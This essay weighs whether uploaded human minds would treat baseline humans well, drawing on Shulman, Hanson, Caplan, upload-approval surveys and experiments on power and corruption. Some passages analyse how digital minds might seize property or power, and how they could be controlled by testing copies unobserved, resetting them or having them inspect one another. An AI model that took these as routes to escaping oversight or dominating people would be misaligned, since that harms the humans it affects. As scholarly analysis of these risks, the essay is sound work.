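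The people who enforce the law would need more than this. Salib and Goldstein begin by assuming that judges, police and even soldiers will generally do what the law requires, though they later relax the assumption and argue that law would still help people coordinate. Human police could not restrain fast uploads with many copies, so at least some of the enforcers would have to be uploads. An upload police force would weigh the same gains and risks as the gang, but it would be better armed and there would be no obvious authority to arrest it. Madison saw this problem in human governments, which must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control themselves.

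Uploading could make some laws easier to enforce. Hanson suggests that police might use "spurs", copies that a person makes for one short task and then ends or retires. A spur could search private records and report only the crimes it found, which would protect privacy, and it would have little time to profit from what it learned. But it might still want to help the person it was copied from, and Hanson expects favouritism among copies to be a worse problem than favouritism within families is today.

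Madison's remedy was to set officials against one another, which works only if they have separate ambitions. Several police forces copied from different people could watch each other, but if every officer were a copy of the same person, little besides that person's conscience would restrain them. If a society divided these powers well, only the few uploads who held them might need stronger restraint than ordinary citizens have. The society could then choose very carefully whom to copy for those posts, unless the uploads best at getting themselves copied filled them first.

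## Selection and surveys: which people would be uploaded and copied

If a firm scans ten people and makes a hundred million copies of one, that person's conscience will matter far more to baseline humans than the consciences of the other nine. A trait that only one human in a million has could become normal among uploads. The morality of uploads would therefore depend on who gets scanned and whose copies multiply.

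### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour uploads who are willing to be deleted. He calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts from how much a person's work varies over a day. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. An employer could save an upload's state when she was at her best, perhaps in the middle of a good morning. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state, let her work for less than an hour, then delete her and start another. For a longer job, the upload would first learn the background, and the employer would then save a new state to copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on the same hardware. It would also mean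 deleting enormous numbers of copies, and a copy who cared about her own future would rather escape than be deleted.

Training could matter even more. An employer could teach a million copies of one upload by different methods, use the copies that did best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. The employer could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, though Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Some improvements would work only on that one person's mind, so a superorganism that had experimented for longer would have an advantage that its rivals could not reproduce.

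Some people already hold views that might make them willing members. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that she dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see the deletion of a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might consider deletion to be death but accept it anyway, as a soldier may accept dying for her country.

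Finally, Shulman, like Hanson, expects copying to drive wages down until they barely cover the rent on an upload's hardware. Suppose an ordinary upload does one unit of work an hour and earns a dollar, just enough to rent her hardware. If a self-sacrificing group does three units an hour on the same hardware, it can cut its price to 50 cents a unit and still make a profit of 50 cents an hour. At that price, the ordinary upload earns only half her rent.

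Even a much smaller advantage would be enough, because nobody would have income to spare. Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market and to make up most of the upload population. This would not require converting any upload to a new morality, because those who wanted to go on living would be unable to afford it.

If economies doubled every few weeks, as some economic models of uploading suggest, a country that allowed the practice might soon be strong enough to impose its will on countries that forbade it. It might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own lives, since each would have a 90 percent chance of dying, but Shulman says that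 for a superorganism it would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day. The survivors could copy themselves onto new hardware built with the spoils of war. If they could double their hardware every month, they would regain their full numbers in a little over three months.

Shulman's example is about two powers made up of uploads, but it also suggests dangers for baseline humans. Humans who kept powerful weapons as a last defence could not deter an enemy that regarded losing nine tenths of its members as routine. Any humans living in the attacking country would also die in the retaliation, and nobody could restore them from a backup.

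### Selfless uploads who are not safe

Members of a superorganism would have different values from most humans, and would accept their own death as a routine part of their work. Competition would have produced these values, and it would favour whatever helped a group to multiply, whether or not that helped humans.

These uploads would resemble the selfless beings whom Dearnaley would trust with great power. A loyal member of a superorganism would want very little for herself, but she might still clear a town of its inhabitants if the group wanted the land. She would be harder to stop than a thief, because humans could not bribe or frighten her.

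The outcome would then depend on the group's aims. Shulman describes a government that tests one saved state thoroughly and copies it billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. It replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, so that no copy's loyalties have time to drift. There might be one such copy for every other resident. Shulman thinks this force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

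Starting every officer from the same tested state could be the best protection available to humans or the worst danger. Officers would not grow corrupt over a long career, and if the state was well chosen, humans would be safer than they have ever been under human police. But if the tests missed a fault, every officer would have it, including those in later generations.

Shulman also suggests that superorganisms that distrust each other could keep a treaty by each contributing copies to joint inspection teams. The teams could send only short, public messages and would regularly revert to an earlier saved state, so that inspectors could not take home what they had learned. A baseline human could not join on the same terms, because nobody can restore her brain to an earlier state. Humans would need an upload they trusted to inspect for them.

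### Hanson's reply

Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that groups can gain a great deal by coordinating, especially in war. But he doubted that they need to share values to do it, since people often coordinate well despite different values and can coordinate badly even when their values are identical.

He pointed out that both evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty mainly on small scales. A single brain has more unified values than a family, and a team has more unified values than a nation. He thinks this is because the parts of a large system have to adapt to different local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting all these changes could take a lot of resources.

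Shulman's remedy is to keep returning copies to one saved state, but they then lose what they have learned. If an employer instead lets copies specialise, one might spend years on bridge design and another on tax law, and Hanson sees no easy way to combine their minds. A single template that was good at the average task might be much worse at each task than a specialist. This objection would be weaker if Dearnaley is right that copies could merge again after months apart. Hanson also thinks that humans are already well adapted to loyal teamwork, so engineers who made an upload still more loyal would probably make her worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

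He expects property, contracts and trade to achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. A copy would start with certain resources, and would know that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. Farmers have long faced a similar threat, since they could starve if they didn't get enough food from their land. Uploads would have one advantage over farmers, because a person could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. A superorganism would already need laws against theft to protect itself from other people's copies, so applying those laws among its own members would cost little extra.

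Shulman's point about thin margins also works in Hanson's favour. Suppose loyalty saves a group 3 percent of its output on contracts and policing but makes its members 5 percent less productive. In a market where everybody barely covers their rent, the loyal group disappears. Nobody knows the real figures, so neither writer can show which kind of group would win.

Hanson's alternative would still change who the typical upload was. He concedes some selection for people who peacefully accept such deals, but thinks it would be much weaker than selection for devotion to a group. He also expects the workers in each line of work to be copies of one highly trained person. These copies would find it somewhat easier to agree with one another, but he sees no reason for this to produce a single group that runs civilisation. He expects uploads to be more relaxed about death than most of us, but otherwise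 recognisably human.

A copy who has agreed to end her life at noon may change her mind before then, so somebody has to enforce the contract, whereas a member of a superorganism would end her life willingly. Courts can enforce such contracts within a country but are much less useful between countries at war. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest in war, which is also when the danger to humans is greatest.

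One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that copies would form a superorganism only if they each put the group's commands above their own lives. Sharing values is not enough, because a million copies who all put their own lives first would share that value and still refuse to die for one another. Copies of an ordinary, fairly selfish person would therefore not form a superorganism just by being copies.

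### Caplan's docile uploads

Bryan Caplan thinks that humans, rather than the market alone, would decide what uploads were like. He predicts that a large majority of uploads would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most humans would feel little sympathy for uploads, and that human laws would reflect this. Humans would at first control which brains were copied and what conditions the copies woke up in, and employers would choose docile people out of self-interest.

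Employers could also learn exactly how much to demand of a worker by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and seeing what they achieved. They could then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it did less. Caplan thinks humans would stay in control as the upload economy grew, because uploads bred for docility would be as unlikely to organise a rebellion as farm animals are.

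Hanson disputed the economics in their debate on Econlib. He said that slaves have rarely been very productive and that pain seems to motivate only the most routine physical work. He compared uploads to the few hundred most productive people alive, who do not need threats of torture to work well. Caplan replied that those people are free to quit, while Stalin's nuclear scientists were not and built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. But one successful programme does not show that the same scientists would have been slower without the terror.

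Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that employers would know so much. If a human owner checked on fast uploads once a day, ordinary workers would experience three or four years between inspections, and the fastest managers might experience thousands. He compared the ordinary workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. McCluskey expected a company under close human control to lose to one whose managers had more freedom, and he asked what would stop uploads from starting their own companies.

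Docility also protects humans only if humans give the orders. In a company of fast uploads, a docile worker would receive thousands of instructions from upload managers for every one from the human owner. If the managers decided to rob the owner, a worker chosen for obedience would be less likely than an ordinary person to object. Humans might be safer with a few stubborn uploads who would refuse an immoral order.

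Caplan thinks his scenario would be a great outcome, with humans "fabulously rich and safe", because he doesn't believe uploads would be conscious. A reader objected that the plan seems to rely on uploads feeling the pain their employers threaten them with. Caplan could answer that an emulation would act afraid whether or not it felt anything. But if Bostrom and Shulman are right that a faithful emulation would be conscious, humans would owe their safety to slavery on a far larger scale than any in history.

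He is much more pessimistic about uploads with ordinary freedom and personalities. In the Econlib debate, he supposed that each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property. Because uploads would live through thousands of years in one calendar year, he put the chance of this happening within that year at around 40 percent, which implies about a hundred generations. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, but the calculation shows why someone who cared only about humans might prefer obedient uploads to decent ones.

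### Who approves of uploading

Employers could choose only from the people they could scan, and the first of these would probably be volunteers. If uploading appealed mainly to ruthless people, the problem would exist before any competition began. A group led by Michael Laakasuo at the University of Helsinki has done most of the relevant research, by asking people what they think of a man who uploads himself.

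*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's brain cells one by one while a computer copies what each cell does. His body then collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated his decision on nine or ten questions, such as how acceptable it was and whether the law should allow it.

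People who enjoyed science fiction approved more of mind uploading in all four studies. People who valued moral purity approved less. In the two studies that measured sexual disgust, people who were more easily disgusted also approved less. In one study, approval did not depend on whether the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

That study, of 160 visitors to a Finnish library, also measured a personality trait called Honesty-Humility. People who score high on it have little interest in manipulating others or in status. Neither the visitors' scores on this trait nor the importance they gave to power predicted whether they approved of uploading. This is mildly reassuring, but a study of 160 people would miss a weak connection more than a third of the time.

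A later survey, *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), found such a connection among 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The questionnaire included nine statements each for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to be calculating and manipulative. One Machiavellian statement was "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Participants also judged 12 dilemmas in which somebody could harm one person for a greater good, such as pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five workmen. The table gives the simple correlations between these measures and approval of the scientist, where 0 means no connection and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

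| Measure | Correlation with approval | Share of the variation in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 3 percent |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 2 percent |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | about 0 |
| Accepting harm for a greater good | 0.26 | 7 percent |
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10 percent |

A correlation of 0.18 is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average Machiavellianism would approve more than the average person, compared with 44 of every 100 people with below-average Machiavellianism. If only the tenth of the population who approved most volunteered for uploading, the average volunteer would be more Machiavellian than about 62 percent of people. Most volunteers would be quite ordinary, but the most Machiavellian 1 percent of the population, whom humans would have most reason to worry about, would make up about 2 percent of the volunteers.

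The finding is also less secure than the size of the sample suggests. Before collecting the data, Laakasuo and colleagues publicly registered a prediction about psychopathy. Their first statistical model showed a weak link, but it disappeared when they removed another connection that was not significant. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and described this analysis as exploratory. The result held when they included all three traits at once. But trying a second trait after the first one fails makes a chance finding more likely, so researchers would need to test Machiavellianism again on new people.

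*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports other answers from the same 1,007 people, so it is not such a test. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in one. People who felt that their lives mattered less in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly more. That correlation was about as strong as the one for Machiavellianism, so volunteers might have slightly less sense of purpose than other people and be slightly more manipulative.

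The link between sexual disgust and disapproval is better supported, since it appeared in two of the Finnish studies and in the 2021 survey. But it is much less useful for predicting how an upload would treat humans.

### Why approval is not selection

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that the risk of callous people exploiting the technology may be "non-trivial". That is reasonable as a warning, but they asked participants about somebody else's decision and never asked whether they wanted to be uploaded themselves.

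The details of the story widen this gap. In the 2021 version, the scientist uploads himself partly because getting permission to experiment on humans would take too long. A participant who thinks that rules are for other people might approve of this shortcut without wanting to be uploaded. Some of the link with Machiavellianism may therefore reflect tolerance of rule-breaking.

Volunteers would still need the approval of whoever paid for the scans. An employer would look for skill and reliability, and the employers in Caplan's scenario would also look for obedience, which manipulative people tend to lack. A rich Machiavellian could pay for his own scan without anyone's approval. After scanning, the makeup of the population would depend far more on how many copies were made of each person than on how many people had volunteered. If 20 of 1,000 volunteers were dangerous but nobody wanted to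 copy them, they would soon be a tiny minority, but if one of them turned out to be the best salesman in the world, his copies might make up a tenth of the population.

Competition might even favour people who dislike the idea of uploading. In one of the 2018 studies, with 221 participants, those who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, although the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for disgust. If people want uploading because they are afraid to die, many enthusiasts would be badly suited to a superorganism, and an employer who needed copies to accept deletion every hour would have to choose other people.

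### Choosing the first uploads

Somebody could also choose the first uploads for their character. *Uploading Brain into Computer: Whom to Upload First?* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a selection process based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts.

The paper's candidates would be volunteers from all over the world, aged between 21 and 65. The ideal candidate is happy with her life, friendly and charitable. She cares about everyone's welfare, is not strongly motivated by power, and avoids conflict. She is also good at understanding other people and at finding new problems, which according to the paper would probably be harder to program than solving them. The process would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. It would also exclude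 the researchers and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

The project first advertises as widely as it can and collects basic facts and a short essay from each applicant. Those who remain then take a series of personality tests. Finally, a small group lives with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, so that the researchers can see what they are like when they are not trying to impress anyone. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that the others could deal with any one who turned dangerous.

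Careful selection has a great advantage over trying to improve everybody's character, because a society might need only ten people out of a million applicants and could reject anyone it had the slightest doubt about. It could then copy the ten it chose as often as it liked.

But some of the details could backfire. The paper recommends making the second stage rather long and tedious, to discourage people who are not interested enough. This would favour applicants who badly wanted to be uploaded, including any patient schemers. A schemer could also give generous answers on a personality test and behave well for months in a shared house, especially if the prize was a kind of immortality. An upload who avoided conflict might be pleasant to live with but fail to stand up to other uploads who were mistreating humans.

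Shulman's method of testing people after the scan would be harder to fool. Researchers could put many copies of a candidate into staged situations in which each copy believed that it had real power and that nobody was watching. They could also observe the software directly while the copy decided what to do. The tests would raise serious moral problems, since each copy might be a conscious person whom the researchers had deceived and might later delete. But unlike an interview, the tests would let researchers see how the candidate behaved when she thought she could act with impunity.

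### Whether good character would last

Even if the selectors chose perfectly, their assessment of the upload would be accurate only on the day of the scan. Feygin and colleagues assume that she would start with the original person's values and then be shaped by her own experiences. If she ran fast, she could have centuries of experience within the first calendar year. Returning her to her original state every week would stop these experiences from accumulating, but she would lose everything she had learned, and competitors who kept their memories might overtake her.

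Resetting her would also do nothing about other people's copies. Suppose the carefully chosen uploads make up 99 percent of the population and spend some of their income on protecting humans. The other 1 percent are a rival group that spends nothing on humans and so multiplies 5 percent faster each week. The rivals would be half the population after about 94 weeks, even if none of the original uploads became a worse person.

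Competition would not necessarily favour cruelty. Employers and customers like people who keep their word and get on with their colleagues, and many kind people are excellent at their jobs. Kindness towards baseline humans would be at risk mainly when it put an upload at a disadvantage, for example if it meant turning down a profitable contract that would leave a town without power. Laws that applied to every upload would remove much of this disadvantage, because rivals would have to turn the contract down too.

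Competition could also push uploads to change themselves in ways that nobody wanted. Shulman worries about alterations that make an upload more productive but might drive her insane or change her values. If one group accepted the risk and prospered, the others would have to do the same or be outcompeted. He thinks that after many rounds the population might have "quite inhuman values", even if every upload had started with a human conscience.

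He advises choosing, testing and cultivating the earliest uploads very carefully, so that they can bring this competition under control before it changes them. They might form benevolent superorganisms and then a single worldwide authority that could limit copying and risky experiments. The character of these first uploads when they were scanned would then matter a great deal, because it would influence the rules for every later upload. But the plan would give a few people more power than any human has ever had, and most of the evidence about their characters would date from before they had it.

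## Laboratory experiments on power and moral conduct

Psychologists can't test uploaded people, but they can give ordinary people a little power and observe how they use it. If they assign the power at random, any difference in behaviour can't be due to the kind of person who seeks power, as it could be with Dearnaley's dictators.

Power in these experiments usually means being able to impose a decision on people who can't impose one in return. Sturm and Antonakis (2013) note in their review of the research, *Interpersonal Power*, that the effects of power are not always bad. Power also frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on who they are.

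### The approach theory of power

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) gives the most influential explanation. Powerful people can get more rewards, and fewer people can stop them, so they pay more attention to what they could gain, feel better, think less deliberately and act more freely. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they watch for danger, pay attention to what others want, and hold back.

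In an early experiment, Galinsky and his co-authors (*From power to action*, 2003) asked some people to write about a time when they had power over somebody, and others about a time when somebody had power over them. They then left each person in a room with an annoying fan blowing on them. The people who had recalled having power were more likely to move the fan or switch it off. In another experiment, people who had recalled having power took more from a shared pool when the task was to take, and gave more when the task was to give.

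According to the approach theory, then, power makes people more likely to do whatever they already feel like doing, selfish or not. Glaucon thought that anyone with the ring of Gyges would turn out to be selfish underneath, but the theory doesn't settle whether he was right. An upload who had always wanted to help her town might help it more, while one who had been honest only out of fear might start to steal.

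Even the helpful upload could be a problem because, according to the same theory, powerful people pay less attention to what others want. She might act on a kind impulse without noticing that the town disliked her plan.

The theory has held up fairly well. In *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, Sabey and colleagues (2025) combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people and called the theory well supported. They found that power was more strongly linked to boldness than a lack of power was to caution, and that feelings explained more of the effect on behaviour than thoughts did. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that the behaviour linked to power included helping and speaking up as well as aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compared power to caffeine, which strengthens tendencies a person already has.

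Having power and feeling powerful can also have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 245 samples and found that feeling powerful predicted behaviour better than holding power did. Holding power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more inhibited, perhaps because some people in powerful positions feel responsible or know that others are watching. An upload who lived among faster uploads might not feel powerful, even if she could quickly ruin a human town. She might then be less reckless, but she might also fail to notice how much harm she could do.

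### Leaders who could pay themselves

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave some students real power over other students' money. In their first experiment, at a Swiss business school, 162 students were leaders and the rest were followers. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much everyone in the group would earn, and the followers, who were in the same room, had no say.

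Leaders could accept a default division that gave them slightly more than each follower, or give up a little to make the shares equal. They could also choose an antisocial option, which gave them 50 extra points but reduced their followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' total by 180. The researchers did not describe any option to the leaders as antisocial.

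The researchers varied power by giving each leader one or three followers and three or four options. The table shows the estimated percentage of leaders who chose an antisocial option.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| **Three options** | 39 | 61 |
| **Four options** | 59 | 78 |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to choose an antisocial option as leaders with the least. But about two in five of the least powerful leaders still chose one when they were anonymous.

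The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81 percent chose the default, 16 percent chose equal shares, and 3 percent chose the antisocial option. The researchers announced these results, so every leader knew what the group expected.

The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All of them started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 leaders, chosen at random, received two more followers, and in the third they also received a fourth option. The other 96 continued as before. These were the payoffs in points, with the leader's first and each follower's second:

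| Option | One follower | Three followers | Three followers and a fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 | 100 and 70 |
| Equal shares | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 | 90 and 90 |
| Antisocial | 150 and 10 | 150 and 50 | 150 and 50 |
| Very antisocial | Not available | Not available | 250 and 10 |

Bendahan and colleagues then looked at the leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option. In the ten decisions of the last two stages, 47 percent of those who received no extra power never chose it, compared with only 19 percent of those who received more power. About half of the more powerful leaders chose an antisocial option at least half the time, while a fifth of the others did.

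The researchers also estimated how many leaders made all five decisions in a stage antisocially, and how many made none of them that way.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained power: all five antisocial | 20 percent | 25 percent | 39 percent |
| Gained power: none antisocial | 40 percent | 34 percent | 22 percent |
| No extra power: all five antisocial | 14 percent | 13 percent | 15 percent |
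| No extra power: none antisocial | 50 percent | 51 percent | 49 percent |

Leaders without extra power behaved about the same throughout, so repeated opportunities did not corrupt them. The others behaved worse as they gained power, mostly in the third stage, when the most profitable option appeared. The smaller change in the second stage could have been due to chance.

### A changed leader or a bigger temptation

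It might seem that power changed these leaders' characters. Bendahan and colleagues suggest something like this with a simple model of guilt. Let *x* be how much a leader takes and *n* the most that the group considers acceptable. She gains *l* for each unit she takes, and feels guilt worth *c* for each unit beyond *n*. Taking *x* units is then worth this much to her:

*l* × *x* − *c* × (*x* − *n*), if *x* is more than *n*

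She breaks the rule only if *l*, the value of each unit to her, is greater than *c*, the guilt she feels for each unit she takes beyond *n*. If *l* is 5 and *c* is 6, she stops at *n*. The researchers assume that power lowers *c*. If *c* falls to 4, every further unit leaves her better off, so she takes as much as she can.

But a leader could behave the same way without changing at all. Suppose breaking the rule makes her feel equally guilty however much she takes, and only a gain of more than 80 points outweighs that guilt. She will refuse when the experimenters offer her 50 extra points and accept when they offer 150.

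The extra followers also make the result harder to interpret. With one follower, a leader who took 50 points made that person lose 60. With three, each lost only 20, so the leader may have felt that she was doing little harm to anyone. The researchers acknowledge this, and point out that officials who steal public money also take only a little from each taxpayer. An upload who took one cent a day from each of eight billion people would collect $80 million a day, and hardly any of them would notice.

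Some evidence suggests that power affects how people think about right and wrong. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied leaders' power in the same two ways and found that leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principles. So larger temptations may not be the whole explanation.

If power mainly offers larger temptations, an upload who loses the power should behave as she did before she had it. If power changes her character, she might still be dangerous to baseline humans afterwards, and so might any copies made from her while she had it.

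### Whether good character protects people

Bendahan and colleagues had measured the leaders' honesty weeks earlier, using a questionnaire from the same family of personality tests as the Honesty-Humility measure in the Finnish study of attitudes to uploading. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial decisions at the start. But the researchers found no sign that power had a smaller effect on them, and concluded that honesty had not protected them from its effects.

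If power makes honest and dishonest leaders worse at the same rate, the honest ones will still tend to behave better. A sample of 168 leaders is also small for detecting differences in how power affects different people. Someone choosing the first uploads should still prefer honest candidates, but shouldn't expect them to behave as well with power as they did without it.

A different measure of character gave more hopeful results. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how important being caring, fair or generous is to a person's sense of who they are. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, they report a survey of 173 working adults and an experiment with 102 students.

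Some of the students wrote about a time when they had power, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance in a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody would win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was strong or weak. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

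Feeling powerful seemed to make some students greedier and others more restrained. If the same held for uploads, power might make a well-chosen upload safer. But these students only remembered having power, and the result depends on comparing small groups. The leaders in the Swiss experiments had real power over other people's pay, which is closer to what an upload would have. The two studies also measured character differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

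Later experiments support the idea that power strengthens whatever a person already thinks. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's summary of Lamprinakos, Stavraki and colleagues (2024), power made people who had been thinking unfavourably about cheating less likely to cheat. It seemed to make them more confident in their own thoughts. An upload who had thought carefully about what she owed humans before gaining power might therefore be more dependable than one who first thought about it afterwards. But if she had concluded that she owed them nothing, power might make her more confident about that too.

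Biology may also matter. In the second Swiss experiment, the estimated effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a related experiment by Nicole Mead and colleagues, who told half of 206 people that they would be the boss in a group task. This increased an exploitative, entitled kind of narcissism among people with high testosterone. Neither team changed anyone's testosterone, so something else about the people with high levels might explain the difference. An upload would have no testosterone, but a faithful copy of a person's brain would have to imitate the hormone's effects.

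### How well the findings replicate

Many experiments on power use some version of a task in which people write about a memory of having power. The task is cheap and harmless, but people may guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Bendahan and colleagues also doubt that remembering power is the same as having it when making a decision.

The method has failed at least one large test. An earlier experiment had found that people who recalled having power were worse at allowing for what somebody else didn't know. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment with about 3,400 people at 20 universities and online, and found almost no effect. It tested only one result from this method, but that result concerned the inattention to other people that should worry baseline humans most.

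Another method of making people feel powerful was to have them stand or sit in expansive poses. A well-known study of 42 people reported that this raised their testosterone and made them take more risks. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried it with 200 people, those who held the poses said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormone levels nor their willingness to take risks changed.

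Research on social class has had similar trouble. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff et al., 2012) reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved worse than others. Drivers of expensive cars more often cut off other drivers and pedestrians. In the laboratory, students led to think of themselves as high in society took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

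The psychologist Gregory Francis soon objected that the results were too consistent. Even if the effect were real, studies of that size should sometimes miss it by chance, so seven successes out of seven suggested that some failures had gone unreported. Larger studies have since found evidence of the opposite effect. Korndörfer, Schmukle and Egloff (2015) analysed big surveys from several countries and found that higher-class people were generally more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help others. These surveys did not repeat Piff's procedures, so they don't show what happened in his studies, but they make it hard to argue from how rich people behave that uploads would be callous.

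Class is also a poor substitute for power, because it mixes power with wealth and respect. Zhang and Wei (2023) separated power from status (the respect that other people give someone) in an analysis of 132 samples. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour, and status with less. The indirect effects, through people's moral thinking, were stronger where people accepted large inequalities of power. So uploads might behave better if they valued humans' respect, and worse if everyone came to think it natural for fast minds to rule slow ones.

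The evidence on helping is more mixed. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, a 2025 paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports that power increases helping more than status does, at least when helping doesn't raise the helper's own status. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people who had been given a temporary sense of power. Overall, this sense of power had no significant effect on how much they helped others.

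That average may combine different effects for public and private helping. The average person with a sense of power was more helpful than about 77 percent of the comparison group when others could see what people did, but less helpful than about 64 percent of it when nobody could. The second effect narrowly missed statistical significance. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would do most things before any human could see them, so she would usually be acting in private, the worse of the two situations. Detailed records that humans could inspect later might help.

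But these figures come from only 23 of the 106 results, and the data need checking. Several entries in Zhu and colleagues' tables pair a negative effect with an entirely positive range of likely values, which is impossible. Two of the largest effects for public helping also come from experiments with the same group sizes and percentages of women as two others in the list, so the analysis may have counted the same people twice.

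### Avoiding temptation

People with good self-control don't seem to spend much time resisting strong urges to do wrong, although people often picture stronger restraint this way.

In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in Germany devices that beeped several times a day for a week. At each beep, people reported what they wanted, whether it conflicted with their other goals and whether they were resisting it. People who scored high on self-control reported less conflict between their desires and their goals and resisted their desires less often.

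*What's So Great About Self-Control?* (Milyavskaya and Inzlicht, 2017) followed 159 students in a similar way and measured their progress towards their goals at the end of the term. Students who had faced more temptations made less progress, but how hard they had tried to resist made no clear difference. Ent, Baumeister and Tice (2015) found that people with more self-control were more likely to choose a quiet place to work over a pleasant but distracting one.

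These studies were mostly observational, so they can't prove that avoiding temptation causes success. Successful people may simply want fewer things that are bad for them. The studies also concern snacks, phones and studying, and an upload with self-control in such matters might still take over a government. But the Swiss experiments also suggest that less temptation leads to better conduct. The researchers randomly assigned leaders their options and number of followers, and leaders with fewer of both behaved much better, although their characters were no different on average.

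A separate theory held that willpower runs out with use. In the best-known experiment, Baumeister and colleagues (1998) sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. These students then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the biscuits kept trying for about 19. Psychologists called the effect "ego depletion", and many smaller studies seemed to confirm it.

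Two large replications did not find the effect. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is almost zero. Baumeister objected that their tiring task was a poor test of the theory. Vohs, who had long worked on the theory, then led a test of 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, and her group found a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations (Vohs and colleagues, 2021).

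If willpower ran out with use, constant temptation would be a serious problem for uploads, because a fast upload might have to resist for centuries of subjective time within one calendar year. These failures weaken that worry, but the laboratory tasks lasted minutes, so they can't show whether anyone's resolve would last for centuries.

Reducing the temptations uploads face might then matter more than strengthening their willpower. Suppose an upload who runs a town's power supply has 1,000 chances a year to steal some of it unseen, and takes one in every 100,000. She will steal about once a century, as she experiences time. If engineers redesign the controls so that she has only ten chances a year, each no more tempting than before, she will steal about once in 10,000 years. To steal that rarely through willpower alone, she would have to give in to temptation a hundred times less often.

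Removing options has a drawback, because being able to do things is a large part of power. An upload who can't divert electricity to steal it may also be unable to divert it to a hospital in an emergency. Somebody also has to decide which options to remove and make sure they stay removed. Uploads could do this for themselves in advance, but human engineers could do it only while they understood the controls better than the uploads did.

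### From a few dollars to a whole town

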